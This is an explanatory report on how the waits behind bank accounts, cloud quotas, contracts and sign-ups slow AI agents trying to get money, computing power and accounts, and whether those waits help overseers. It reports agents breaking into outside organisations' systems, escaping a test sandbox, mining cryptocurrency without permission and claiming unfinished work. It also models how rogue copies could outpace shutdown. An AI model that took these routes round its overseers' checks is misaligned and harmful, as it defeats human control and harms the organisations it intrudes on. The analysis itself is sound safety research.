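The second account, *168 Cycles Blocked*, describes an agent that ran for about 33 days with 41 goals. It completed 27, but nine were blocked because it lacked a password, an access key or an account. When it tried to join the freelancing sites Upwork and Fiverr, an invisible CAPTCHA rejected it. The agent estimates that its browser scored about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, while such sites typically require at least 0.5.

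Some of the goals depended on one another, and the agent reported that a single sign-up held up three of them. It had three articles ready for Dev.to, a site for programmers, but needed a person to create an account and provide a key. Until the articles were published, it couldn't build a readership there either.

Outside institutions caused only some of these delays. Two of the four missing credentials were for the agent's own email inbox and database. Its operator could presumably have supplied these in minutes, but the agent spent 33 days waiting for them.

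The account also needs some caution because the agent judged for itself why each goal had failed, and blamed none of the failures on its own mistakes. At one point it gives the blocked share of its goals as 78%, although nine out of 41 is 22%. The list of missing credentials is more credible than the conclusion that the agent could have completed every goal with them.

### Times compared

The table brings together the times for each process. "Queue" includes the time that staff spend on the check itself.

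| Process | Typical time | Slow cases | Who must act | Main cause of the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal bank account, UK | Up to 1 day (Lloyds, NatWest) | 63 days to open 99% (Bank of Ireland UK) | Applicant, sometimes bank staff | Missing document or queue |
| Business bank account, UK | Average of 4 to 30 days | 31 to 152 days to open 99% | Directors, owners and bank staff | Queue |
| Corporate client of a large bank | 90 to 120 days (vendor figure, Encompass) | Varies by country and service | Client's owners and bank staff | Queue and missing documents |
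| Company registration | Under 2 hours in Estonia | Varies by country | Founders and registry | Missing document or queue |
| Cloud account | Minutes | Varies by provider | Holder of the card and phone | Missing card or phone code |
| Larger quota of AI chips | Varies by provider and size of request | Provider may refuse | Provider's software or staff | Queue |
| Purchase from a new supplier | Varies by company | Security or legal review may fail | Budget holder, security team, lawyers and finance | Queue |
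| Payment of an invoice | Often 30 days | Customer may pay late | Customer's finance department | Fixed period in the contract |
| US defence contract above $250,000 | Median of 32 days (2022) | At least 4 years (2018 audit) | Bidders and officials | Fixed bidding period, then queue |
| Website sign-up | About 2 minutes for a person (single case) | Still blocked after 33 days (single case) | Agent's operator | Missing account or password |

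## Which ways of gaining money, computing power and accounts depend on these waits?

Opening a bank account, buying from a new supplier and signing a contract all depend heavily on waiting for people and institutions. Using an account the agent already has, creating a cryptocurrency wallet and breaking into someone else's computers involve much less of this waiting, so an agent that can choose among all these methods may get what it needs quickly even when some approvals are slow.

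### The fastest route sets the time

A *route* is one sequence of steps by which an agent could reach a resource or goal. Each route takes as long as its critical path, but the goal takes only as long as the fastest route that works:

time to reach the goal = the smallest value of (W/s + L) among the feasible routes

As before, *W/s* is the agent's working time and *L* is the sum of the waits.

Suppose an agent working at human speed needs to rent servers. It could open a business bank account and pay from that, which takes 4 hours of work and 11 days of waiting, or use its operator's existing cloud account, which takes 4 hours of work and no waiting. If the bank doubled its processing time to 22 days, the agent could still get servers in 4 hours through the cloud account. If the operator instead removed its access to that account, the agent would need more than 11 days. An agent ten times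 as fast would finish the cloud route in 24 minutes but save less than 4 hours on the bank route.

A route is feasible only if the agent can complete it and it yields enough. There are many more ways to get $10 than $10 million. An agent that doesn't know which routes will work can try several at once. If five routes each had a 20% chance of success and the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one would work is 67%. But if all five required a passport, trying five would be no better than trying one.

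Some goals require several resources. An agent that could get money in a day but an account only in three weeks would need three weeks to get both, even if it pursued them at the same time. A slow approval therefore still matters when every way to get an essential resource requires it.

### Resources the agent already has

An agent acting within its existing permissions needs no further approval, so most of the time a task takes is the agent's own working time. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) describes an agent with access to its operator's Amazon Web Services account. In May 2026 it rented five large servers to scan a hobbyists' computer network and ran up a $6,531 bill in 24 hours. A server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done the job. The operator had set no spending limit, and nobody had to approve the rental. Amazon later reduced the bill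 to $1,894.

The agent was doing its assigned task badly, not gathering resources for itself. But the case shows how quickly an agent can get computing power through existing access. A quota might have blocked the same request from a new customer.

Agents also increasingly have access to financial tools. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, examined more than 1,000 publicly listed connections between AI models and financial software. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a growing share of the connections published between December 2024 and July 2025 let agents carry out transactions, such as transferring assets, rather than only read data. The institute didn't check whether the connections worked as their publishers claimed.

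The operator's limits determine how much an agent can gain this way. An agent with a prepaid card can spend only what is on it, while one with a large company's cloud account might be able to rent thousands of processors. The operator can also withdraw access, but that doesn't recover money already spent.

### Accounts opened lawfully

An agent that needs a new business bank account spends most of the time waiting, since average opening times in the UK range from four days to a month and the forms take at most a few hours. A cloud account takes minutes to open, but only if someone supplies a card and a phone.

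Having an account does not in itself bring in money. Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk*, an undated website, is the public log of an AI agent given $100 and 60 days to earn $10,000 honestly. A person opened the bank-side accounts, which an AI legally can't do according to the log, and gave the agent a prepaid card. By the end of the second day, the agent had attracted 24 visitors and sold nothing. It had also found a similar AI-run business that still reported no revenue after about 200 days.

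Two days are too few to judge the project, and the agent writes its own log. Still, 200 days without a sale is longer than the slowest 1% of account openings took at most of the banks compared earlier. A new business may wait much longer for customers than for a bank account.

### Cryptocurrency

Software can create a cryptocurrency wallet in seconds without anyone's approval, and whoever holds the wallet's secret key controls the money in it. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, consider such wallets necessary for an agent that supports itself, because it has no legal identity and so can't open a bank account. They also note that some providers of AI models and cloud computing now accept cryptocurrency directly. An agent that pays them this way doesn't have to exchange its money for pounds or dollars, which usually involves an identity check.

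However, a new wallet is empty. Cryptocurrency removes the approval step for holding and sending money, but someone still has to pay the agent.

The amounts vary widely. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 BBC report about Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account and wallet that became a cryptocurrency millionaire. Most similar agents also depend on issuing novelty coins, so a change in one platform's rules could end their income. One such success is weak evidence of what another agent could earn, because a novelty coin's value depends on how many people want to buy it.

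An agent with enough computing power could also mine cryptocurrency, which requires no customer. According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba reported in a December 2025 study that an experimental agent had left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission.

### Purchases and contracts

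Contracts can yield the most computing power of any lawful route, but they involve the most approval steps. In the earlier example of a purchase from a new supplier, the approvals happened one after another and took 18 working days in total, so an hour of drafting by the agent would be less than 1% of the total time.

Small purchases can be much faster if a company lets its agents spend up to a certain amount without asking. The agent is then using a resource it already has, and only purchases above the limit have to wait for approval.

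### Persuading or paying people

A person can provide what an agent lacks, such as a passport, a phone or a bank account. Qu and colleagues mention a website where agents can already hire people for tasks in the physical world. The agent still has to wait for the bank if the person opens a new account, but not if they let it use an existing one.

Waits for someone's agreement are much easier to shorten when any one of many people can give it, because the agent can ask them all at once. If each stranger has a 0.1% chance of agreeing within a day, an agent that writes to 1,000 of them has a 63% chance of at least one acceptance in that time. Asking more people doesn't help with a purchase that only the finance director can approve.

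AI agents' known lawful earnings are small. In September 2026, an AI agent "about 12 days old" emailed the philosopher Henry Shevlin to ask for paid work to cover its running costs. Shevlin posted about the email, which led to a commission worth $8 (Bronsdon, 2026, *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its ‘Life’*).

Fraud could bring in far more. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, METR's 2024 analysis of "rogue replication", in which agents gather resources and multiply outside human control, lists email fraud against businesses as a possible source of income. Such fraud still depends on the victim's response, and a company's payment approvals can delay or stop it.

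### Unauthorised access to computers

An agent that breaks into a computer doesn't have to wait for approval. Several incidents in 2026 showed that agents can do this. They all happened during cybersecurity tests, most of which gave the agents a practice target to attack.

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. By the time of the disclosure, Anthropic had managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

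In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Santander, the fastest of the four banks compared earlier, takes four days on average to open a business account, about three times as long as the active work in the longest run. The comparison is rough because the runs were attempts to solve an exercise and don't show how long an agent would need to obtain a particular resource.

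One of these runs also illustrates the fastest-route rule. The agent needed an account with a public service, which required an email address, and getting one seemed to require a phone number. It tried to find money for a phone number and failed. The phone check delayed the agent only until it found another way to register, after which it continued with its task.

Other companies reported similar incidents:

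- In August, Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes this to a configuration error, as in Anthropic's case.
- In September, Google confirmed that Gemini models had entered three companies' servers in May. According to Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, they reportedly retrieved no information.

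Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* that the testing company Irregular accidentally gave Meta's model internet access. Irregular was also the outside tester in Anthropic's and Google's cases, so the three companies' disclosures are not fully independent and may partly reflect the practices of one supplier.

OpenAI's agents, by contrast, got out of an isolated test environment by themselves and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an intrusion lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment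 and security efforts* (2026) that the model then took unauthorised actions online.

Anthropic's models were running without the cybersecurity safeguards in its released products, and the company considers what they did unlikely in ordinary use. The incidents are therefore strong evidence that agents can gain access without anyone's approval, but a poor guide to how often they would try.

It is also unclear how much an agent could gain this way. Anthropic's models obtained data and login details, but the company reports no case in which they gained money or a lasting supply of computing power. Criminals have used agents to collect login details on a larger scale. In September, SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) described a campaign that took thousands of login details in under six hours. A human attacker had first broken into an organisation's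 cloud systems and set up the agents.

### The routes compared

Entries marked (J) are judgements based on how each route works, not measurements.

| Route | Approval steps | What takes most of the time | How much it can yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources already given | None within the agent's permissions | Work | Up to the operator's limits; $6,531 of cloud services in a day in one case |
| Accounts opened lawfully | Identity and ownership checks, sometimes a quota request | Waiting, except for basic cloud accounts | Access to payments and servers, but no money |
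| Cryptocurrency | None for a wallet; usually an identity check to exchange the money | Waiting for someone to pay (J) | Usually little, occasionally a great deal (J) |
| Purchases and contracts | Budget, security, legal and supplier checks | Waiting | More computing power than any other lawful route (J) |
| Persuading or paying people | The person's consent and any checks they must pass | Waiting (J) | $8 in one case; potentially far more through fraud (J) |
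| Unauthorised access | None | Work | Data and login details in known cases; possibly a lot of computing power until someone notices (J) |

Larger amounts of new resources tend to require more approvals when they are obtained lawfully. A cloud provider will let a stranger rent one server with a payment card but will want a contract before reserving a thousand. Unauthorised access doesn't follow this pattern, because an intruder in a large company's account might be able to use a quota that the company spent months negotiating.

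The fastest feasible route therefore depends on both the agent's abilities and its willingness to break the law or disobey its operator. A law-abiding, obedient agent may have to wait weeks for a large amount of computing power, while one that ignores the law and its instructions may not have to wait at all, though it could lose access as soon as the computers' owner notices.

### Can agents complete the steps?

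The best-known early test of these abilities is UK AISI's *RepliBench*, from 2025. It covers four things an agent would have to do to spread across the internet without human help:

- obtain a copy of its own weights, the numbers that make up the model
- get money or computing power
- install itself on new computers
- keep its access to them and avoid coming back under human control

The institute divided these abilities into 20 groups of tasks, such as signing up for a cloud account or sending a cryptocurrency payment. It ran the tests in an isolated environment and simulated outside services where possible. The best of the seven models scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups, and above 50% on the hardest versions of the tasks in 9 groups.

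These scores treat a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. A model that succeeded in 7% of its attempts would score 52%, assuming the attempts were independent. A model that scores above 50% may therefore still fail most of its attempts.

The models were good at renting suitable servers and handling cryptocurrency. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. All of them failed a simple know-your-customer (KYC) check that asked for an identity document and a matching photograph, though the institute expected this to change as image generation improved. Some models failed for reasons other than a lack of ability, such as stopping early, claiming to have finished work they hadn't done, or refusing to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated.

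According to the institute's later report, on 11 of the 20 groups the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. The models were better at getting money and computing power than at installing themselves and keeping their access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) still described models as unable to reliably pass identity checks for cloud computing.

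Much stronger models have since replaced the ones in these findings. In May 2026, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, published newer results on models copying themselves to other computers. Live Science reports that the success rate rose within a year from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's. The researchers had told the models to copy themselves and had made the target computers vulnerable, so real targets would probably be harder.

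None of these tests measures how long a real institution takes. A simulated cloud provider can accept an application within seconds, and a simulated bank has no queue. Agents that score better may be able to use more routes, but they would wait just as long on each one. Even if agents' success on a simulated identity check rose from 0% to 100%, NatWest would still take an average of 23 days to open a business account.

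### Could an agent pay its own way?

An agent outside its operator's control would need computing power to keep running. In the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball argues that the cost of this computing power is the only thing intrinsic to AI that stops it from copying itself without limit. Running another copy of ordinary software costs almost nothing, but every copy of a large AI model needs expensive hardware and electricity. Jeff Watkins, an AI consultant, told Live Science that a model as powerful as Claude Mythos needs so many resources that it could not feasibly copy itself for now.

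Qu and colleagues express the financial condition as a formula:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

*E[R]* is an agent's expected revenue over a given period. The costs on the right are for running the model (*C_inf*), using outside tools (*C_tool*), renting servers and storage (*C_cloud*), paying transaction fees (*C_tx*) and repeating failed work (*C_retry*). An agent that meets this condition can keep running without a sponsor.

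Judging by the few available figures, small agents might come close to covering their own costs. Qu and colleagues cite an operating cost of about $1 an hour for one model, or $168 for a week of continuous use. They also cite a developer whose agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. At that hourly rate, the agent would have had about $32 left for its other costs. The $8 that Bronsdon paid would have covered eight hours of operation, and the $6,531 that one agent spent in a day through its operator's account would cover about 272 days. Access to an existing account could therefore matter far more to such an agent than any known earnings from small jobs.

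Qu and colleagues nevertheless expect self-supporting agents soon. They argue that the main components already exist, including wallets, cloud services that software can rent, and paid online work. They acknowledge that the financial evidence is incomplete, because most tests give agents isolated tasks instead of asking them to run a business for months. They also expect websites to ban many agents or stop them with identity checks, but they think these controls would make self-supporting agents rarer and could not prevent them.

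METR's 2024 analysis found no decisive barrier to agents multiplying outside human control until they could do the work of a very large number of people, potentially millions.

Ball, too, considers self-supporting agents inevitable. Some might do freelance work, but Ball expects competition to push their pay down until it barely covers their costs. Others might turn to crime because it pays better. Ball also reports meeting people, some of them wealthy, who intend to release such agents. Anyone who did so could open the accounts and provide the first funds in advance, so the agent wouldn't have to wait for either.

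The argument from cost is also weaker if the agent doesn't pay for its computing power. If it broke into a computer, the owner would pay until someone noticed. The main limit would then be how long the agent could go undetected. Large models are harder to hide because they use a lot of computing power and moving them produces a lot of network traffic.

Earning enough also isn't sufficient if people keep shutting the agent down. Qu and colleagues add the condition that a group of agents must start new copies faster than people remove old ones. A wait for each new account makes this harder. If every copy applies for accounts at regular intervals and faces the same chance of shutdown each day, the average number of new copies it starts is

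(average lifetime / time between applications) × e^(−wait / average lifetime)

Suppose a copy survives for five days on average and applies for a new account every two days. If accounts opened immediately, it would start 2.5 new copies on average, and the group would grow. If each application took six days and lapsed if someone shut down the copy that made it, the average would fall to 0.75, and the group would die out. A surviving copy might be able to take over the application, which would weaken the effect.

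These numbers are invented, but they show that a wait of a few days can determine whether such a group grows or shrinks. A ten-minute wait for an ordinary cloud account would make almost no difference. For agents that need powerful AI chips, the wait for a larger quota would therefore matter more than the wait for an account.

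## Can the waits be shortened or avoided?

Agents and their operators can lawfully shorten many of these waits, and a few online services already let an agent sign up and pay with almost no delay. Most methods get a person's decision before the agent needs it. They help much less with a bank's review of a complicated company or a cloud provider's decision on a large request for AI chips, because the agent and its operator control neither the decision nor its timing.

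### Better planning by the agent

An agent can shorten some waits without anyone else changing how they work. The simplest way is to ask early. In the earlier 40-hour project, asking early cut the calendar time from 104 hours to 72, the length of the longest wait.

Sending questions together saves time when the same person has to answer several. Suppose again that nine out of ten replies take 1 hour and the tenth takes 72 hours. Seven questions, each sent after the previous answer, take an average of 57 hours. One message with all seven takes an average of about 8 hours, if the person answers it as quickly as a single question. Longer messages tend to get slower replies, but even if this one took twice as long, the agent would save about 41 hours.

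Bundling works less well when each answer determines the next question. With three yes-or-no questions in a row, an agent asking everything at once would have to include a follow-up for every combination of earlier answers. The list would grow from three questions to seven, and four of the person's answers would go unused.

If either of two people is allowed to decide, the agent can ask both. Each has a 10% chance of being slow, so the chance that both are slow is 1% if their delays are independent. The average wait falls from 8 hours to under 2, but every question interrupts two people.

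The agent can also guess the answer and keep working. Suppose a reply takes 3 hours and the work that depends on it takes 4. An agent that waits finishes after 7 hours. One that guesses finishes after 4 hours if it is right, and after 7 if it is wrong and has to start again when the reply arrives. If it guesses correctly 80% of the time, the average is 4.6 hours. Guessing suits only work that the agent can undo. Drafting a setup for the wrong plan wastes a few minutes of computing, while paying for the wrong plan may waste a year's subscription.

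Working on other tasks meanwhile raises throughput but doesn't bring the delayed task any closer to completion.

### Standing authority

*Standing authority* is permission that someone gives an agent in advance for a class of actions. A manager might set a spending limit, list the suppliers the agent may use, or supply the passwords it will need. This removes the wait for every action the permission covers, but the agent still has to wait for the permission itself and for approval of anything outside it.

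Suppose a project needs ten purchases, one after another, and finance takes 20 hours to approve each. The approvals add 200 hours. If purchases within a spending limit need no approval, and 95% of purchases are within it, approvals add an average of only 10 hours, although there is a 40% chance that at least one purchase will have to wait. If finance takes two weeks to agree on the limit, the first project would have been faster without it, but the limit will have saved time overall by the end of the second.

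About a quarter of the stops that Anthropic recorded in Claude Code concerned access or approval, so standing authority could prevent at most that share. It would help some agents more, such as the one that spent 33 days without credentials for its own email inbox and database.

Spending limits also make it less risky to give an agent access to money. In a system that the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare designed with the payments company Stripe, an agent can by default spend no more than $100 a month with any one provider (Cloudflare, 2026). The agent that ran up a $6,531 cloud bill in 24 hours would have reached that limit in about 22 minutes at its average rate. But the limit applies to each provider separately, so an agent that used ten providers could spend $1,000 a month.

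In August 2026, Cloudflare announced a wallet that works like a prepaid card. 爱范儿's *AI终于能自己花钱了，曾让半个互联网崩溃的公司，给Agent做了个支付宝* (2026) explains that a person controls a main wallet and moves money into a separate one for the agent. If the agent's wallet holds $10, the agent can lose at most $10, so the owner has little reason to approve each payment.

Limits on individual payments give weaker protection. According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026), Cloudflare's spending controls apply to single payments, not to sequences of them. A limit of $10 per payment would not by itself stop an agent from making fifty $10 payments if its wallet held enough money.

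Permissions may also need renewing. Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, recommends that companies reassess their controls whenever they update an agent's model, connect it to a new tool, change its prompt or broaden its mandate. *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026) reports that he would make the reviews more thorough when the risk is higher. If every review were equally thorough, a company that changes its agents every week could replace many small approvals with a permanent queue of reviews.

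The time that standing authority saves therefore depends on how well people can predict which actions will be safe. In *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, Gong (2026) argues that the economic value of agents in finance comes from widening the range of actions that people can safely delegate, rather than from giving agents as much freedom as possible. A narrow permission that covers most of an agent's routine payments could save nearly as much time as an unlimited one.

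### Institutions that automate their own checks

An agent's operator can't give it standing authority to pass a bank's checks, but the bank can speed up those checks. In *Reasoning agents enter the onboarding process for banks*, Patil, Bid and Basu (2026) predict that banks will use AI agents to coordinate know-your-customer (KYC) checks that separate teams now carry out one after another. All three work at IBM, which sells AI systems to banks, so their forecast is weak evidence of how much time banks will save.

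Four checks that take 1, 2, 3 and 5 days need 11 days in sequence but only 5 if they run at the same time. However, some checks have to follow others. For example, a bank can't check whether a company's owners are under sanctions until it knows who they are.

Automating simple applications can lower the average wait without speeding up difficult ones. If Lloyds raised the share of business accounts it opens on the same day from 47% to 80%, and the others still took about 11 days, the average would fall from 6 days to just over 2. But an agent acting for a company with owners in several countries might wait as long as before.

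Whether the difficult cases also speed up depends on how much staff time the simple ones used. If a reviewer can handle 10 applications a day and receives 9, the average time is 1 day. If software takes over three of the nine, the queue formula gives 0.25 days for the other six. But if those six are slower to review, and the reviewer can handle only 7 like them a day, the average is still 1 day, because the three that the software took over needed little of the reviewer's time.

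Digital identities could shorten another step, in which a person photographs their passport and face. Daly reports that Sweden and Norway issue digital credentials for banking, and that Singapore offers residents a similar service for government and business websites. The EU has told its member states to offer every citizen a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, and banks are supposed to accept it by 2027. The European Commission doubts that every country will meet the deadline. In the United States, each state makes its own arrangements, and only some offer a digital driving licence.

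An agent could then present its owner's credential without asking the owner for new photographs. The bank would still have to trace a company's owners, assess the risk and decide whether to accept the customer. Judging by the UK figures, these steps probably account for most of the wait for a business account.

### Services that let agents sign up and pay

Until recently, an AI agent usually had to hand the job of buying an online service to a person. *Beyond the Sum* (Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino, 2024), written by two employees of a payments start-up, describes an entrepreneur setting up a software business. To register a domain name, the entrepreneur has to create an account, enter card details and type in a code sent by phone. Cloud computing and other services then require similar steps.

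In February 2026 Alchemy, a company that supplies data from blockchains (the shared ledgers that record cryptocurrency transactions), began letting agents do all of this from a wallet. The date comes from digitalbytes, in *AI agents now have on-chain credit scores*. A purchase works as follows, according to Crawford, in *AI agents can now use Alchemy autonomously, no humans required*, and Base's *Alchemy Agentic Gateway*:

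1. The agent has a wallet containing USDC, a stablecoin, which is a cryptocurrency designed to keep a steady value, in this case one dollar.
2. The agent signs a message with the wallet's secret key. The signature identifies the customer, so there is no username or password.
3. The agent requests some data, such as the current price of a cryptocurrency.
4. If payment is due, Alchemy's server replies with the web's standard code for "payment required", which is 402, along with the amount and instructions.
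5. The agent sends the money, using a payment standard called x402. A service run by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase verifies and settles the payment.
6. Alchemy sends the data and deducts the cost from the agent's balance. When the balance runs out, the agent returns to step 4.

Alchemy advertises "no contracts, no approval process, no waiting", and an agent can start with $1. If the service works as described, an agent can get an account almost immediately instead of waiting for a person to respond.

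Nobody has to approve the purchase, but a person or company is still legally responsible for it because, as digitalbytes notes, no country treats AI agents as legal persons. Someone also has to put money in the wallet, unless the agent has earned it. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2026) explains that identity checks usually take place where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money. The check may therefore have happened months before the agent's purchase, and Alchemy doesn't have to repeat it.

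Cloudflare and Stripe's system, which entered public beta in April 2026, makes the responsible person more visible. The user first signs in to Stripe. The agent then picks a service from a catalogue, and Stripe vouches for the user's identity. Cloudflare automatically opens an account if the user doesn't have one and gives the agent the credentials it needs. Stripe also sends Cloudflare a token for charging the user, so the agent never sees the card number. The agent can then buy a domain name and put a website online.

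| | Ordinary sign-up | Cloudflare through Stripe | Alchemy from a wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Personal details, often a phone code | Stripe vouches for a signed-in user | Signature from the wallet |
| Payment | Person enters card details | Stripe provides a payment token | Agent pays in USDC |
| What a person still does | Completes the forms | Signs in, accepts Cloudflare's terms and adds a payment method if there is none | Funds the wallet, unless the agent has earned the money |
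| Remaining wait | Until the person responds | Until the person responds, if any of these steps is missing | Almost none once the wallet has money |

PPC Land's *Cloudflare lets AI agents open accounts, buy domains and ship code* (2026) notes that a person must still accept the terms and may have to add a payment method, despite the announcement's promise of no manual steps. These steps take a minute or two if the user is at the keyboard, but if the request arrives at night, the agent may have to wait until morning.

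Such services are still limited. When Cloudflare announced its wallets in August, customers could only reserve a name for one. In late September the company introduced a tool that lets businesses charge agents a small fee per use, instead of requiring a person to take out a subscription. Only selected buyers and sellers in the United States could use it, according to Grigera Naón (2026), in *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents*.

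The services also suit some purchases much better than others. Blockchain data costs very little to supply, so a seller paid in advance loses almost nothing if a customer is dishonest. A provider that reserves thousands of AI chips for months takes a much larger risk, so it has more reason to ask who the customer is.

### Know your agent

Banks and card networks are developing checks for agents that make larger or more sensitive payments. Proposed *know your agent* (KYA) checks would establish who operates an agent, who answers for it and what it may do. In September 2026, Ant International, a payments company, began working with Mastercard and Visa on a framework that would let card networks, digital wallets and marketplaces recognise each other's trusted agents (Gordon, *Know your agent*, 2026).

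One purpose of proving who authorised an agent is to prevent mistaken refusals. Fraud systems look for unusual behaviour, such as a purchase at 3 a.m. from a server with no sign of a person using the website. Lev Brodsky of FinteqHub, a payments company, observes that legitimate agents behave this way too. With proof of authorisation, an agent would be less likely to have its payment blocked and have to wait for its owner to sort out the problem.

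In one of two pilots that Daly (2026) describes in *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud*, an agent starts a payment for an invoice that the buyer has already approved. Billtrust, which handles suppliers' invoices, uses Visa's system to verify the agent, and another company, BILL, then completes the payment. A person no longer has to make the payment, but it still has to wait for the buyer to approve the invoice.

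In the second pilot, Kinexys, the blockchain unit of J.P. Morgan Payments, tested an agent that manages a euro account in Frankfurt for the South Korean company Hyundai Card. When the account needs money, the agent can ask to exchange currency. Kinexys's own agent checks the request against a digitally signed mandate that Hyundai Card wrote in advance, then carries out the trade, refuses it or sends it to a person for review.

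A trade within the mandate could therefore go through without a human reply, while an unusual one would still wait for a person. Unlike an informal instruction from a manager, the mandate is a standing authority that the bank can check for itself. But Kinexys has so far tested only an arrangement between one customer's agent and its own. Brodsky expects that until payment and fraud systems widely support KYA, agents will be able to make only payments that a person has already approved.

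KYA also doesn't replace KYC. An agent can prove that it acts for a company only if the bank already knows the company, so a new business customer would still have to wait for its account. At first, KYA may add a wait, because someone has to register the agent and agree on what it may do.

Some people hope an agent's record of past behaviour could replace slower checks. According to digitalbytes, a set of public registries on the Ethereum blockchain has let agents build an identity and collect ratings from others since January 2026. These ratings are only useful if they are hard to fake. In February, the security company Socket found that an agent had opened 103 pull requests across 95 software projects within days of creating its profile, partly to build a reputation. People usually need months or years to earn trust through contributions, so a system that relied on the number of contributions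 would offer much less protection.

### Banks that keep agents out

Some parts of the financial industry are developing ways for agents to access their services, but several large US banks are restricting them. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in October that Morgan Stanley had begun blocking other companies' agents from its platforms, and that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi were also imposing restrictions. In most cases, the customer had given an agent their username and password. Most banks forbid this and require customers to log in themselves.

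A customer therefore can't always give an agent standing authority over their own money. Most of the banks already let agents view account information without acting on it, or plan to. An agent with this access can check immediately whether there is enough money to pay a bill, but then has to ask the customer to pay it. The bank has no queue in this case, so the whole delay is the time the customer takes to respond.

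Mills relies largely on unnamed sources, who also described agents that contacted call centres or seemed to act without instructions. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed rogue agents on its platforms. Mills doesn't say how many accounts were involved, so the report is better evidence of the banks' policies than of how often agents misbehave.

Stolen or false credentials can also let an agent avoid a wait. One bank executive told Mills that their bank struggled to tell agents that had the customer's permission from agents that didn't. Pape (2026) reports in *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* that speakers at a June conference had already warned that banks' fraud and identity controls were not designed for software acting as the customer.

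Andrew Shikiar heads the FIDO Alliance, which develops secure login standards. He told Daly that banks are right to limit agents until they can verify an agent's identity and mandate. He favours having the agent present a signed credential from a particular person, stating what that person has authorised it to do. Banks might then replace a general ban with a check that takes seconds.

Better identification would not settle who pays for a mistake. If an agent misunderstands its instructions and sends $5,000 to the wrong supplier, the customer, the bank and the company that built the agent could blame one another. PPC Land calls responsibility for unintended purchases an open question in Cloudflare's system too. Lu-Hai Liang (2026) reports in *UK Finance prepares for AI agents, wants clarity on digital verification* that UK Finance, which represents British banks, wants clearer rules on digital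 verification. Until courts or regulators decide who is liable, a bank that might have to cover the loss has good reason to ask the customer to confirm each payment, even if it can process payments quickly.

Companies other than banks also keep agents out. Upwork and Fiverr, for example, use invisible CAPTCHAs, which an agent would not get past by planning better or having money in a wallet.

### Hiring a person to do the step

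If a step requires physical work, a signature or a visit to an office, an agent can pay someone to do it. RentAHuman, a website launched in 2026, lets agents search for workers by skill, location and price, and book them through software. People can also post jobs there with a budget. Workers near the location apply, and the site holds the payment until the chosen worker finishes.

Workers greatly outnumber jobs on RentAHuman. On 20 February 2026 the site listed 303 open jobs and claimed 539,000 registered workers, or almost 1,800 per job, according to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026). By December, it claimed more than 787,000 profiles. But a registered worker may never look at the site again, and a job in a particular town may attract nobody.

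It is also unclear how many of the jobs come from agents. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 981 listings from 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman, and notes that the platform labels some job-posting accounts as agents or bots. In one documented case, a worker stood in the centre of Budapest with a sign saying that an AI had hired them. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes the site's success as symbolic so far.

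An agent that hires someone no longer depends on its operator's free time, but it has to wait for that person to accept the job, do it and prove that they have done it. YeckehZaare found that proof could mean revealing an identity or location, posting something publicly from a personal account, or submitting to repeated checks later. If the agent or its operator has to examine a photograph before releasing the payment, that adds another approval step.

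None of these sources gives the time from posting a job to finishing it, so the figures here are hypothetical. Suppose an operator would need two days to find time to take a document to a government office, while a hired worker could deliver it in four hours. If the office then takes ten days to process the document, hiring the worker reduces the total from 12 days to just over 10. The worker would save a much larger share of the total if the visit were the last step, as with collecting a parcel or checking whether a shop is open.

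A hired worker also can't take over the legal role of the agent's owner. The worker can deliver a company's papers to a bank, but the bank still has to identify the company's directors and owners, and it will take as long to review the papers as if a director had brought them.

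## Do the waits make AI agents safer?

Waits make AI agents safer when someone uses the time to notice a problem and stop it. When an agent needs approval, a refusal can also stop it even if nobody is watching. But a slow approval gives little protection if nobody checks on the agent in the meantime and the approver barely reads the request.

### Delay and refusal

Suppose an agent starts acting against its operator's intentions and applies for an account that would help it. Its overseers need 24 hours to notice and cut off its access. If the account takes 48 hours to approve, they have 24 hours to spare. If the agent can get what it needs in 2 hours by another route, such as using a stolen password, they are 22 hours late. In general,

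time to spare = time the route takes − time the overseers need

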